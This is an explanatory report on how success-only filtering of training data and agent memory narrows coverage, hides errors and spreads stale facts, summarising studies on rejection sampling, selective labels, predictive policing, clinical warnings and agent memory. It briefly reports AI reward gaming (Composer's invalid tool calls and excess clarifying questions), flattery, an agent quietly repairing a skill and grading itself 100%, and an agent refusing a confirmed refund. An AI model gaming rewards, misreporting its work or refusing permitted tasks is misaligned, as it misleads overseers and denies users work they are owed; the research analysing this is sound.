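A filter that keeps only good answers also determines which questions the next version trains on. When every answer to a question fails, the filter removes the question from the training data along with the answers. This happens even if the judge makes no mistakes, so better ratings alone would not prevent it. The same loss occurs when a filter selects which past cases an agent keeps in memory.

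### How a request drops out

Meta uses rejection sampling to build training data for its AI characters. For each recent request, Nie and colleagues pick the most suitable model from a pool that includes larger models than the one Meta serves to users. That model writes several responses, and the best one enters the training set if its score reaches a threshold. If none does, the training set loses the request as well as the failed responses.

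Suppose employees ask the benefits assistant 1,000 easy questions and 1,000 hard ones, and it correctly answers 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. If the company keeps only the correct answers, it has 900 easy cases and 200 hard ones. The share of hard questions falls from half of the traffic to 18% of the kept data.

Making several attempts at each question can restore some of the hard questions' share of the data if the company, like Meta, keeps at most one answer per question. With eight attempts, a hard question has an 83% chance of getting at least one correct answer, and hard questions would then make up 45% of the kept data. If the company instead keeps every correct answer, the hard questions' share stays at 18% however many attempts the model makes. Extra attempts do little for the hardest questions. If the model is right only 1% of the time, eight attempts produce a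 correct answer in 8% of cases.

The share of hard questions in the kept data shrinks from round to round if training on mostly easy cases makes the model better at those and worse at the rest. This doesn't happen automatically, because employees keep asking hard questions. If the next version answers 95% of easy questions and 15% of hard ones correctly, hard questions fall to 14% of the kept data. Researchers call this tail narrowing, because rare and difficult cases lie in the thin ends, or tails, of a distribution.

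A fixed threshold can also remove requests that aren't especially hard. Nie and colleagues found that their reward model gave systematically lower scores to longer conversations, so its scores weren't comparable between requests. When they selected the requests with the lowest average scores to find hard ones, role play and romance were over-represented by a factor of four. A fixed threshold on the same scores would probably remove too many of these conversations.

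### Wrong answers that pass as successes

So far the judge has been perfect. Now suppose that it approves 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones:

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong before filtering | 10% | 80% | 45% |
| Right answers kept | 855 | 190 | 1,045 |
| Wrong answers kept | 30 | 240 | 270 |
| Wrong after filtering | 3% | 56% | 21% |

The judge is equally accurate on both kinds of question. More than half of the kept hard cases are wrong because the model originally gave four times as many wrong answers as right ones.

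This filter still lowers the error rate from 45% to 21% overall, and lowers it for both kinds of question. In the odds model, k is 0.30/0.95, or 0.32. But the filtered data cover hard questions poorly. Only 14% of the kept data are correct answers to hard questions, and hard questions account for 89% of the remaining errors.

A reviewer who checks 100 random kept cases would find about 20 errors and might consider that tolerable. About 33 of those cases would be hard questions, and 18 of those would be wrong. The reviewer would notice this only by checking the hard questions separately. If the company also takes its test questions from the kept data, the test will count the 240 wrong answers as correct.

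More attempts make this problem harder to see. With eight attempts per question, 99% of hard questions get at least one approved answer, so the kept data seem to cover almost all of them. If the company picks one approved answer at random for each question, 56% of the chosen answers are still wrong.

### Experiments on tail narrowing

The term "tail narrowing" comes from earlier work on model collapse. In *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024) studied the effect in models that learn from their own correct solutions. They used four language models with seven or eight billion parameters and several sets of mathematics problems.

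In the first round, the researchers trained each model on the solutions that came with the problems. In each later round, the latest version of the model wrote several solutions to every problem, a program kept those with the right final answer, and the researchers retrained the original model on them. Most of the improvement came early, and progress stopped after the third round. With only one or two attempts per problem, three of the four models ended up worse than they had been after training on the supplied solutions.

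As expected, the models' successful solutions were shorter than the supplied ones and used more predictable wording, and a smaller share of them were for difficult problems. When Ding and colleagues added a supplied solution for every problem a model had failed to solve, accuracy rose at every number of attempts they tested. This suggests that leaving those problems out had contributed to the lower accuracy, although the added solutions may also have helped because they were better written.

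They then tried two kinds of remedy for problems that a model solved less than half the time. One was brute force, with up to 128 extra attempts. The other was to give the model hints. The most successful kind of hint supplied the first steps of a known solution, adding more steps after each failure, and let the model finish. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on tests from the three collections that also supplied the training problems:

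| Model | Supplied solutions | Own successes, 8 attempts | Up to 128 extra attempts | Partial solutions as hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21.0 | 21.5 | 23.8 | 25.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.3 | 36.9 | 37.6 | 41.6 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 50.0 | 52.2 | 52.4 | 55.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.3 | 25.2 | 28.3 | 31.2 |

Training four models on their own successes improved two and made the other two worse. Llama 2's successes covered only 53% of the problems. Making seven times as many attempts raised coverage to 81%, while using partial solutions raised it to 82% with only 1.6 times the original number of attempts.

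Higher coverage alone wasn't enough. When the researchers gave Llama 2 the final answer and asked for the reasoning, coverage reached 99%, but accuracy was only 23.4%. Showing it the complete solution raised coverage to 99.9% and accuracy to 24.3%. Models given either kind of help sometimes skipped steps. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the program checked only the final answer, so it could accept faulty reasoning that reached the right number.

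Success-only training also slightly improved Llama 3's average on three tests from other collections, from 38.7% to 39.1%. The gains reported for Llama 2 and Mistral on those tests are less certain because the two models' published starting scores are identical in every digit, probably due to a copying error in at least one of them.

Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, repeated the experiment with models that read images as well as text. Several of them had worked on the earlier study, so this isn't fully independent confirmation. The "Matthew effect" is a sociologist's term for the rich getting richer, and here it refers to easy problems taking up a growing share of the training data.

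Two models, Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2.5-4B, each went through five rounds of training on their own correct answers to a set of 7,980 mathematics problems with pictures. The problems were spread fairly evenly over five levels of difficulty, but the easiest level made up 51.1% of Qwen's correct answers and the hardest 1.5%. Over the rounds, problems that the model always solved took up a growing share, while those it solved a quarter of the time gradually disappeared.

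The answers to hard problems also became less thorough. In the first round, harder problems got longer answers. By the fifth round, answers to the hardest problems had shrunk by 56.5% to an average of 136 tokens, the shortest of any difficulty level. Some successful answers gave a conclusion with no reasoning.

Despite the narrowing, the training worked well overall. Qwen's average over three tests rose from 31.2% to 41.0% with eight attempts per problem. Doubling the attempts to 16 added only 0.4 points. Guo and colleagues then compared four remedies, with these average scores after the last round:

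| Remedy | Qwen, 8 attempts | Qwen, 16 attempts | InternVL, 8 attempts | InternVL, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 41.4 | 48.3 | 49.6 |
| Keep at most four correct answers per problem | 41.8 | 42.4 | 49.4 | 47.9 |
| Repeat answers until all solved problems appear equally often | 42.8 | 42.3 | 50.0 | 51.9 |
| Make more attempts at problems with more failures | 42.5 | 42.0 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
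| Restart from the middle of earlier successful answers | 42.3 | 43.9 | 50.8 | 50.0 |

The largest gain in the table is 2.6 points, and two remedies lowered InternVL's score at 16 attempts. The paper's abstract reports an average gain of 3.86 points. That figure matches the average gain from the best remedy in each of the four settings, measured only on the test most similar to the training problems.

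Repeating answers had the strongest effect on the mix of problems. With 16 attempts, it cut the easiest level's share of Qwen's training data from 51.1% to 24.8% and raised the hardest level's share from 1.5% to 6.6%. But neither repetition nor restarting from a successful answer can recover a problem that the model never solved. Ding and colleagues could recover such problems because they had known solutions, which a company would have to pay someone to write.

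### How Composer avoided bad scores

Discarding failures can also teach a model to produce the kind of failure that gets discarded. Cursor's two problems with Composer, mentioned earlier, show how this works. Jackson and colleagues describe both problems without giving the reward formula, so the numbers below are invented.

Suppose a completed task scores +1 and a failed one −1. On a task where Composer succeeds 20% of the time, a genuine attempt scores −0.6 on average. If Composer makes an invalid tool call instead, the engineers' program discards the example without scoring it.

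Discarding invalid calls probably makes them more likely indirectly. Each penalty for a genuine attempt makes such attempts less likely on similar tasks, which leaves more probability for other outputs, including invalid calls. Discarded examples don't change the weights, so the invalid calls receive no penalty to offset this. Once Cursor counted invalid calls as failures, they scored −1, worse than the −0.6 for trying.

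The old rule would also have distorted any success rate calculated from the training data. Suppose Composer solves 20 of 100 hard tasks. If it then starts making invalid calls on 60 of the 80 it fails, the rule discards those 60, leaving 20 successes and 20 failures. The measured success rate rises from 20% to 50%, although Composer solves no more tasks than before.

The reward for edits created a similar incentive to ask clarifying questions. With the same invented scores, an edit with a 40% chance of success averages −0.2 and a question scores 0, so asking is better.

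Cursor wanted Composer to ask when a request was ambiguous. But because of a quirk in the reward, Composer was never penalized for asking too often.

The feedback in Cursor's and Meta's products did not show whether a clarifying question had been useful. Cursor's reward treated the missing result as harmless, which led it to overvalue these questions. Meta's thumbs-up models undervalued them by counting the missing result as a lack of success.

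### Whether exploits work as bug reports

Jackson and colleagues argue that such exploits are easier to catch in live training than in a simulation, because real users notice when their work isn't getting done. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. They conclude that each attempted exploit "essentially becomes a bug report" for improving the training system.

The case of the clarifying questions supports this view, because the engineers were tracking how often Composer edited code and the exploit changed that number. Meta also learned from the failure of version 12. The reward model's preference for that version was unusually strong on user traffic, but on internal traffic it rated the new responses higher in only 43.7% of comparisons. Nie and colleagues now treat a large gap as a warning and aim to keep the preference rate below 65%. The next three versions stayed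 within that limit, and engagement rose again.

The claim is weaker for exploits that users like or can't detect. ChatGPT's flattery did well in OpenAI's A/B test, and the paid evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues missed more of the model's errors after its training than before.

Jackson and colleagues also write, correctly, that if the reward "truly captures what users want", a higher reward means a better model by definition. But both of Composer's exploits arose because the reward didn't capture what users wanted.

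Cursor's examples can't show how often exploits go unnoticed, because a company can only describe the exploits it has found. Jackson and colleagues don't report how long either exploit lasted or how many users it affected. Their account shows that monitoring can turn an exploit into a useful report, but not that it usually does.

### Outcomes that nobody gets to see

In many settings, a decision determines whether anyone learns if it was right. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) gives the example of bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge releases that person.

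Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 70 of them, or 10%, fail to return. Of the 300 who stay in jail, 120 would have failed to return. The rate for all 1,000 would therefore be 19%, but outcomes are recorded only for the 700 who were released. Comparing defendants with similar files may not solve the problem, because the judge may have seen something in court that isn't in the file.

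A company can go back and check an unrated answer, but nobody can check what a jailed defendant would have done if released. A benefits assistant that passes difficult questions to the personnel department leaves the same gap, since nobody can tell from its log whether its own answers would have been right.

Weighting the recorded cases often doesn't make up for the missing ones. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections can fail even when the data include everything the judge knew. For example, if judges never release a certain kind of defendant, inverse-probability weighting has no released defendants of that kind to weight.

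Methods for evaluating a new system on such records have improved. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes work by Ben-Michael and colleagues that gives common rules of thumb a stronger statistical basis and applies the methods to a real criminal justice setting.

The problem grows when a system's decisions produce its next training data. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses software that sends police to the areas where it predicts the most crime and then learns from the crimes they find there.

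The model is an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each of two areas. Each day, someone draws a ball at random and an officer goes to the matching area. The ball goes back into the urn, and if the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes in too. The mix of colours represents the system's estimate of crime in the two areas.

If crime is equally common in both areas, the mix of balls in the urn settles at a level that depends on the starting balls and early luck, so the system never learns that the areas are the same. If the officer finds crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to the other, every patrol eventually goes to the second area, though a fair split would be 48% to 52%.

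The odds model explains why. The chance that a new ball belongs to the second area follows the same formula, with k = 11/10 = 1.1. But new balls join the old ones instead of replacing them, so the mix can change extremely slowly. Starting from an even mix and ignoring random variation, the number of balls from the first area would have to grow about 3.5 billion-fold before the second area held 90% of the total. In practice, early luck would matter far more for areas this similar.

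The drift is faster when old records expire and the areas differ more. Ensign and colleagues used an urn model to simulate two areas of Oakland, California, with past police records and estimates of actual drug use. Each ball in the urn had a 1% chance of disappearing per day, to represent records expiring. The first area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days its share converged to 100%.

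Crime reports from residents limit the drift because they don't depend on where the police go. If these reports and police discoveries have equal weight, the researchers' formula gives the first area about 60% of patrols, which is much closer to 56.7% but still too high.

One remedy is to discard crime records in proportion to each area's share of police patrols. If 90% of patrols go to one area and 10% to another, the program drops 90% of the crimes found in the first and 10% of those found in the second. If crime rates are equal, both areas then contribute the same number of records. This is also rejection sampling, but it corrects for where the system sent patrols instead of favoring successful cases.

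The remedy brought the simulated patrols close to the right proportions, both in the urn model and in a version of PredPol, a commercial policing program. The remedy works only if police find crimes, and residents report them, in proportion to how often they occur. Ensign and colleagues point out that crime reporting varies by area and type of crime.

### Warnings that prevent the event they predict

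A medical warning can be correct and still look like a false alarm in the records. Suppose 100 patients share certain signs of danger, and 40 of them would die without extra treatment. A model warns the doctors, who save 20 of the 40. The records now show a 20% death rate for patients with those signs.

A new model trained on these records predicts a risk of 20%. If the hospital issues warnings only above 30%, the warnings stop and the death rate returns to 40%. The next retraining could bring the warnings back. Unlike the forecasts in the earlier bank example, which helped cause the outcomes they predicted, a successful warning here looks wrong afterwards because it prevented the death it warned of.

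In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) simulated this effect with records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They varied how often doctors followed the model's warnings and how well the treatment worked. In each case they set the model to catch 90% of deaths, then measured its specificity, the share of survivors for whom it gave no warning.

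Vaid and colleagues found that a model that predicts deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after a single retraining. One model can also damage another's data. When they built a death-prediction model after a kidney-injury model was already in use, it lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. When both models ran together, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. None of the updating methods worked in every case, and the researchers suggest that hospitals may have to record when doctors used a model.

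The ranges are wide because hospitals rarely know in advance how often doctors will act on warnings or how much doing so will help. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, tried to measure both for CHARTwatch, a system that has warned staff at a Toronto hospital about deteriorating patients since 2020. They surveyed clinicians and reviewed patient charts for 100 consecutive alerts, then used the results to choose realistic settings for retraining simulations.

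The damage was much smaller than in Vaid's simulations. The observed alerts most resembled a simulation in which an alert prevents the predicted event 10% of the time. At each retraining, the model's ability to rank patients by risk fell by less than 2%, but the losses added up.

Colacci and colleagues found that it may help to exclude from the training data patients who had an alert but didn't deteriorate, since treatment may have saved them. But this also removes genuine false alarms. Suppose that of 100 patients with alerts, 30 deteriorate, treatment saves 10, and the other 60 were never in danger. The rule removes 70 patients and keeps only the 30 whose deterioration confirmed the alert. The next model then learns nothing from the old one's false alarms, which is the same loss a success-only log causes.

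Prevented events can also mislead a hospital that monitors its model but never retrains it. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* describes a simulation in which clinicians treated more patients because of a model's warnings. The model's measured accuracy fell sharply as treatment became more frequent and more effective, although its ability to predict untreated outcomes hadn't changed. A hospital that relied on the measured accuracy might replace a model that was saving lives.

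*Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes a similar problem in building the fourth version of a Scottish tool that predicts emergency hospital admissions. Family doctors could already see the third version's scores and might have acted on them, which would affect the data for the new version.

### Keeping the failures

The most direct response to these problems is to record failures as failures and learn from them. *Agentic Routing* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for OpenSquilla, a system that chooses which language model handles each step of an agent's work. Its log stores the situation, the available models, the model chosen, the outcome and the cost.

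One argument is that a deployed AI system can avoid repeating its mistakes if it learns from the results of its earlier choices instead of copying them. If it gives a difficult step to a weak model and the step fails, the record of that failure is evidence against making the same choice again. A success-only filter would delete that record, and a system that copied old choices would repeat the mistake.

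The paper lists five conditions for this to work:

- The log must cover enough alternatives, so the system sometimes tries a model it wouldn't normally choose.
- The analysis must correct for the old system's preferences, which requires a record of how likely each choice was.
- The data must contain both successes and failures.
- The system must be able to trace a final result back to the individual steps that caused it.
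- The checks that decide whether a step succeeded must be reliable.

Unless the system sometimes tries other models, its log can show that the chosen model failed, but not whether another would have succeeded. This is the selective-labels problem. If the system sends 5% of difficult steps to a model it would otherwise avoid, each of those results can stand for 20 similar cases.

Reliable checks are harder to guarantee. Some of OpenSquilla's checks can be pass-or-fail tests of a program, but others can be scores from a language model. If that model has outdated information and approves "12 weeks", the log records a success, and separating the choice from the outcome doesn't help.

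The experiments in *Agentic Routing* show that the system can save money. On one set of agent tasks, it scored 93.1 at 2 cents per task, compared with 93.4 at 22 cents for a fixed strong model in another agent system. The experiments don't test the argument about repeated errors, because they don't follow several generations of the system as each learns from the previous one's log. Resistance to repeated error is therefore a plausible design goal that has not been measured.

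There is better evidence that training on failures can correct specific faults. Meta's AI characters often replied in English to people who wrote in Hindi. The reward model was biased towards the English replies, so rejection sampling with it would have tended to keep the fault. Nie and colleagues collected failures from live traffic, built training examples from them and added human comparisons to correct the reward model. On a difficult test set, the failure rate fell from 75% to 1.5%.

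Guo and colleagues also had their models correct failed attempts instead of discarding them, then filtered out corrected answers that contained no reasoning. Qwen's average score reached 44.2%, compared with 42.9% without this filter and about 41% when trained on successes alone.

Reinforcement learning can use failures without correcting them first. Meta's engineers switched to GRPO, a method that compares several responses to the same prompt. In an A/B test, people used the product 1.5% more regularly with GRPO than with the previous method, which also learned from rejected responses. Nie and colleagues think GRPO did better because it uses the scores of all the responses.

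This kind of training needs both good and bad answers to a question, so it draws more on harder questions. In the benefits example, eight attempts give a mixed result for 83% of the hard questions but only 57% of the easy ones. If the model gets a question right 1% of the time, however, eight attempts give a mixed result only 8% of the time, so the hardest questions still contribute little to training.

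Nie and colleagues use a related rule to choose prompts for reinforcement learning. They prefer prompts whose responses vary widely in score, which they found to be a better sign of difficulty than a low average. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a right answer. The variance is 0.16 for the hard questions, 0.09 for the easy ones, and almost zero for a question the model never solves.

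Sampling hard questions more often can backfire if the judge is unreliable. Suppose the benefits company goes back to using the judge that approves 30% of wrong answers, and collects hard cases until it has 885 to match its 885 easy ones. More than half of those hard cases have wrong answers, so the error rate of the kept data rises from 21% to 30%. If someone instead checks the hard answers more carefully, so that only 5% of the wrong ones pass, the error rate with the same number of hard and easy cases is about 10%.

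## How errors persist in an agent's stored memory

An agent that stores its past solutions and reuses them as examples for similar tasks can repeat old errors even without retraining. If the agent imitates a wrong solution and stores the result, its memory then holds two wrong solutions, and a later search is more likely to find one of them.

Suppose the benefits assistant's memory holds four answers of "12 weeks", and an engineer adds the correct answer, "16 weeks". For each new question, the assistant picks a stored answer at random, repeats it and stores the result. After 95 more questions the memory holds 100 answers, and on average 80 of them are wrong. As with the urn in the policing example, the result depends heavily on the first few picks. About one time in three, fewer than 10 of the 100 answers are right. Deleting the four original records would not help much, because on average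 76 copies of them would remain, all with recent dates.

### How closely agents follow their memory

Agents search their memory for similar cases, and they can ignore what they find. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that the more a new task resembled the task in a retrieved record, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. The paper calls this experience-following. It helps when the stored solution is right, but when the solution is wrong, it carries the error into the new task, which the paper calls error propagation.

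They tested three agents, mostly using the small model GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one predicted the path a car should take, and one identified attacks on networks of connected devices. Each started with 100 or 180 stored examples and then worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks under four storage rules. The table shows the share of tasks each agent got right:

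| Storage rule | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the initial examples, add nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Store everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Store what a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Store what a strict judge approves | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything gave the worst result for all three agents, though the difference was tiny for network attacks. The strict judge is labelled human evaluation in the paper, but the researchers simulated it by comparing each output with the known correct answer. The last row therefore shows what a nearly perfect check could achieve, whereas real reviewers would miss some errors.

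The language model was a much weaker judge. In the health-records test, it approved about 1,780 new records, but the agent got only about 750 tasks right, so more than half of the new records were wrong. Accuracy still almost doubled compared with the fixed memory, probably because the correct records covered many more kinds of question than the initial 100 did. In the driving test, the same kind of judge left the agent worse off than if it had stored nothing.

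To measure the damage from wrong records, Xiong and colleagues repeated the driving test with the same retrieved cases but replaced the agent's stored paths with the correct ones. The agent did better with the corrected records from the start. When it stored everything or let the language model choose what to store, the gap grew as the memory filled up, as one would expect if the agent were copying old errors into new records. With the strict judge, the gap shrank, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did better with its own records than with the corrected ones.

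### Checking a record before storing it

A company usually has no correct answer to check an agent's work against, so the agent or a related model often grades it. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) studies agents that score wrong episodes in their memory too highly and then reuse them as good examples. It proposes using a more independent signal to find these episodes and lower their scores. The agent can then keep them as examples of wrong answers.

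Another model isn't necessarily a better judge. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) argues that a judge's ability to grade answers without a reference is limited by its ability to solve the problem itself. Even when the verdict is correct, an agent may have succeeded by luck and may store the wrong lesson, a risk that *Lessons from Luck* (2026) examines.

Still, a moderately good check can remove many errors. In *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026), 80% of one set of candidate lessons were correct. A check kept 90% of the correct lessons and rejected 60% of the wrong ones, raising the share of correct lessons to 90%. In the odds model, k would be 40/90, or 0.44.

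The same paper tested the effect of a single wrong lesson. In retail tasks where the agent had retrieved a lesson that people had confirmed was wrong, it made the corresponding error in 50% of 60 runs. Removing the lesson but keeping the other retrieved records lowered the error rate to 30% and raised the success rate from 40% to 55%. The lesson did harm, but it wasn't the only cause of the error.

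### Deleting records that don't help

A team can also judge a record by how well it works once stored. Xiong and colleagues tried two simple deletion rules. One removed records that the agent had rarely retrieved recently. The other removed records that the agent had retrieved several times with poor results on average, as rated by the same judge that had decided what to store.

| Judge | Deletion rule | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
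|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | None | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Language model | Rarely retrieved | 30.3% | 36.4% | 59.6% |
| Language model | Poor results | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |
| Strict | None | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| Strict | Rarely retrieved | 39.0% | 50.9% | 61.8% |
| Strict | Poor results | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |

Deleting rarely used records made the memories much smaller and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. Deleting records based on their results helped all three agents when the judge was strict. Part of the gain came from removing records that were similar to a new task but didn't lead to a similar solution, so a correct record can still be a poor example.

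When the language model was the judge, deleting records by their results cut the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%. Xiong and colleagues explain that the judge had too little knowledge of the task and sometimes removed useful examples. The agent also ended up with 1,115 records, compared with 1,083 when nothing was deleted, so the judge must have approved more answers than before, even though fewer of them were right.

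The researchers also combined the two deletion rules. With the strict judge, the health-records agent then reached 42.9% accuracy with 248 records, about a quarter of the number without deletion. Under the paper's formula, the combined rule deletes only records that fail both tests. But it left fewer records than either rule alone, so the experiments seem to have deleted records that failed either test.

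### Bad skills that a lenient judge keeps

Agents also store skills, which are written procedures or small programs for one type of task. A wrong skill can do more damage than a wrong case because the agent may apply it to every task of that type. *SkillFlow* (2026) found that after an agent stored an incorrect skill, the flaw often carried over to later tasks. But agents can improve their stored skills over time by revising them, and Claude Opus 4.6 was the clearest example.

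Zhang, Cui and colleagues write in *Library Drift* that when an agent keeps adding skills without managing them, searches find the right skill less often, unsuitable skills end up in the prompt, and performance stops improving. They cite a benchmark on which skills written by language models brought no gain, while skills curated by people raised the success rate by 16.2 percentage points.

The usual remedy is to track how tasks turn out when the agent uses each skill, and to retire the skills that do badly. This requires a judge that detects failures. *The Blind Curator* (2026), by the same team, shows that false passes (failures that the judge approves) can stop retirement completely.

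Suppose a program retires a skill if a judge approves fewer than half of its results, and a bad skill produces right results 20% of the time. The judge from the previous section, which approves 95% of right results and 30% of wrong ones, would approve 43% of this skill's results, so the program would retire it. If the judge approved 40% of wrong results instead, it would approve 51% overall, and the program would keep the skill however much data it collected. Mistakes that are equally common in both directions are less harmful. A judge that reversed 30% of all its verdicts at random would approve only 38% of the results.

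Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern when they added errors to a reliable score in a report-writing task. Retirement still worked with random errors, but false passes stopped it once they exceeded a sharp threshold. Overall quality often stayed the same, so a team watching only the average score wouldn't have noticed the failure. Quality fell when the false passes also left the agent with too little material for new skills. The researchers recommend testing the judge before launch by inserting known defects into finished work and counting how many it misses.

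A judge that passes this test may not stay reliable. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a robot simulation in which engineers tuned a controller on verified successes, and its success rate rose from 66.8% to 97.0%. Some failures left the object hovering instead of in place. An image-based judge approved 31.1% of these failures before the tuning and 50.0% afterwards, because a larger share of them then happened below the rim of a tray, where the judge rarely noticed them.

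An agent can also hide a defect by repairing it. *AEVAL* (2026) reports a case from a live product in which an agent was supposed to test a new skill that lacked a configuration entry. The first run failed, so the agent quietly fixed the skill and ran it again. It then gave the skill a score of 100%, using checks it had written after seeing the corrected output.

Retiring too many skills is also a mistake. Some programs compare results with and without a skill and retire it if there is no difference. *Beyond Gain* (2026) points out that the results are the same when the model has learned to succeed without the skill, but also when it fails both with and without it. The paper therefore recommends basing the decision on how well the model performs without the skill.

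### When a correct memory goes out of date

A record can also be right when the agent stores it and become wrong later, as policy pages and training data do. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, May 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether assistants notice that a record has become wrong when nobody tells them directly.

Each of the benchmark's 400 scenarios contains an "implicit conflict", in which a later remark makes an earlier memory invalid without contradicting it. In some scenarios both remarks concern the same fact, as when a user who lived in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In harder ones, a user who cycles to work every day might mention months later that they have broken a leg, and the assistant has to infer that they won't be cycling for a while.

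The researchers ask three kinds of question about each scenario:

- A direct question asks whether the old fact still holds, such as whether the user still cycles to work.
- A false-premise question takes the old fact for granted, such as a request for a bicycle maintenance plan because the user rides every day.
- A practical request mentions neither fact but depends on the new one, such as a request for this week's commuting plan.

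These are some of the scores, averaged over the two types of conflict:

| System | Direct question | False premise | Practical request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

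Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the existing models. It usually answered direct questions correctly but accepted most false premises. Stronger models have come out since May, so current scores may well be higher.

LightMem is a memory system that stores extracts from conversations and searches them. Its search returned the new remark for 77.5% of the direct and false-premise questions, but the assistant still got 56% of those direct questions and 99% of those false-premise questions wrong. The failure began when LightMem stored the new remark. It found the old memory at that point in 60.5% of cases, but marked only 3.3% of those old entries for an update.

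CUPMem, the researchers' prototype, decides at that moment whether to keep each related memory, replace it, mark it as outdated or mark the current fact as unknown. This helped most with false premises and was much less successful with practical requests, where the larger Gemini model did better without it. In another team's tests, described below, a simplified version of CUPMem answered only 43% of false-premise questions correctly.

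### Old and new facts in the same prompt

An outdated fact harms accuracy more than an irrelevant one. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two models four numbered statements and told them that a higher number meant a newer fact. When the statements were the current fact and three unrelated ones, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. The researchers then replaced one unrelated statement with the outdated version of the fact. Accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) and 87.8% for the newer Qwen3 (14 billion). All 50 wrong answers gave the outdated fact.

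The "new" facts in this test were invented, such as a different author for *The Marriage of Figaro*. The outdated facts often matched the models' training data, so training may have contributed to the errors. It could also contribute to the benefits assistant's errors if it had made "12 weeks" the likely answer.

*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tested whether agents act on updated facts. In the customer-service tasks, for example, a user agrees on a refund and changes the amount in a later conversation, and the agent must pay the latest amount. Across three models and three fields of work, agents that searched old conversations succeeded in 30% to 95% of tasks with updated facts. Agents with a memory that replaced old values did better, succeeding in 70% to 100% with a list of facts and 80% to 100% with a summary that a model rewrote after every conversation.

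The agent often failed to use current values that the search had found. In one set of tests with GPT-4.1-mini, the search found all the current values 55 times, but the agent acted on them only 30 times. Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model, had the same weakness in a smaller test, succeeding in 75% of the tasks with search and in all of them with either kind of updated memory. Combining search with a list of facts was worse than using the list alone, because the search reintroduced old values.

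Even with a full record of the conversations, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in only 75% of the refund tasks, because it sometimes quoted the right amount and then declined to pay it. It wrote that the record of the change "traces back only to my own confirmation messages" and asked for a supervisor's approval. The benchmark counted this as a failure, but a company might prefer an agent that doesn't accept its own earlier statements as evidence.

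Replacing old values also has drawbacks. In a test by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026, *PACMI*), a system that rewrote its memories in place answered 42% of questions about the past correctly, compared with 95% to 100% for systems that kept the old records. *KEEPER* (2026) notes that repeated rewriting can also carry an existing error forward, because the model copies a wrong claim from one version of its memory to the next.

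Validity dates prevent the loss of old records, but someone has to notice first that something has changed. For skills, a program can detect some of these changes. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents SkillGuard, which extracts a skill's assumptions about its surroundings, such as a package version, and compares them with current conditions. It raised no false alarms in 599 cases without a harmful change and, with the best model, found 76% of the known harmful changes. It can only check assumptions that can be identified from the skill's documentation.

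### Records that came from other records

An agent may have derived other memories from an outdated one. If the benefits assistant used "12 weeks" to work out an employee's return date and then planned a handover around it, correcting the first record leaves the date and the plan wrong. The system in *PACMI* stores links between memories that support or use one another. When a new fact replaces an old one, the system follows these links and marks the dependent records as needing a check or as historical only, while keeping the original text.

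On a benchmark of 300 questions, this system answered 99% correctly, and the best alternative answered 90%. The links contributed little to that score. When the system didn't follow them, it made 11 errors instead of 3, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). A separate check for false premises mattered much more. Without it, the system got 50 of 100 false-premise questions wrong instead of 3. The researchers suggest that the links made little difference because each case had only six earlier memories, so the model usually saw the new fact anyway. They supplied the correct links themselves, and the system made four times as many extra model calls as its closest competitors.

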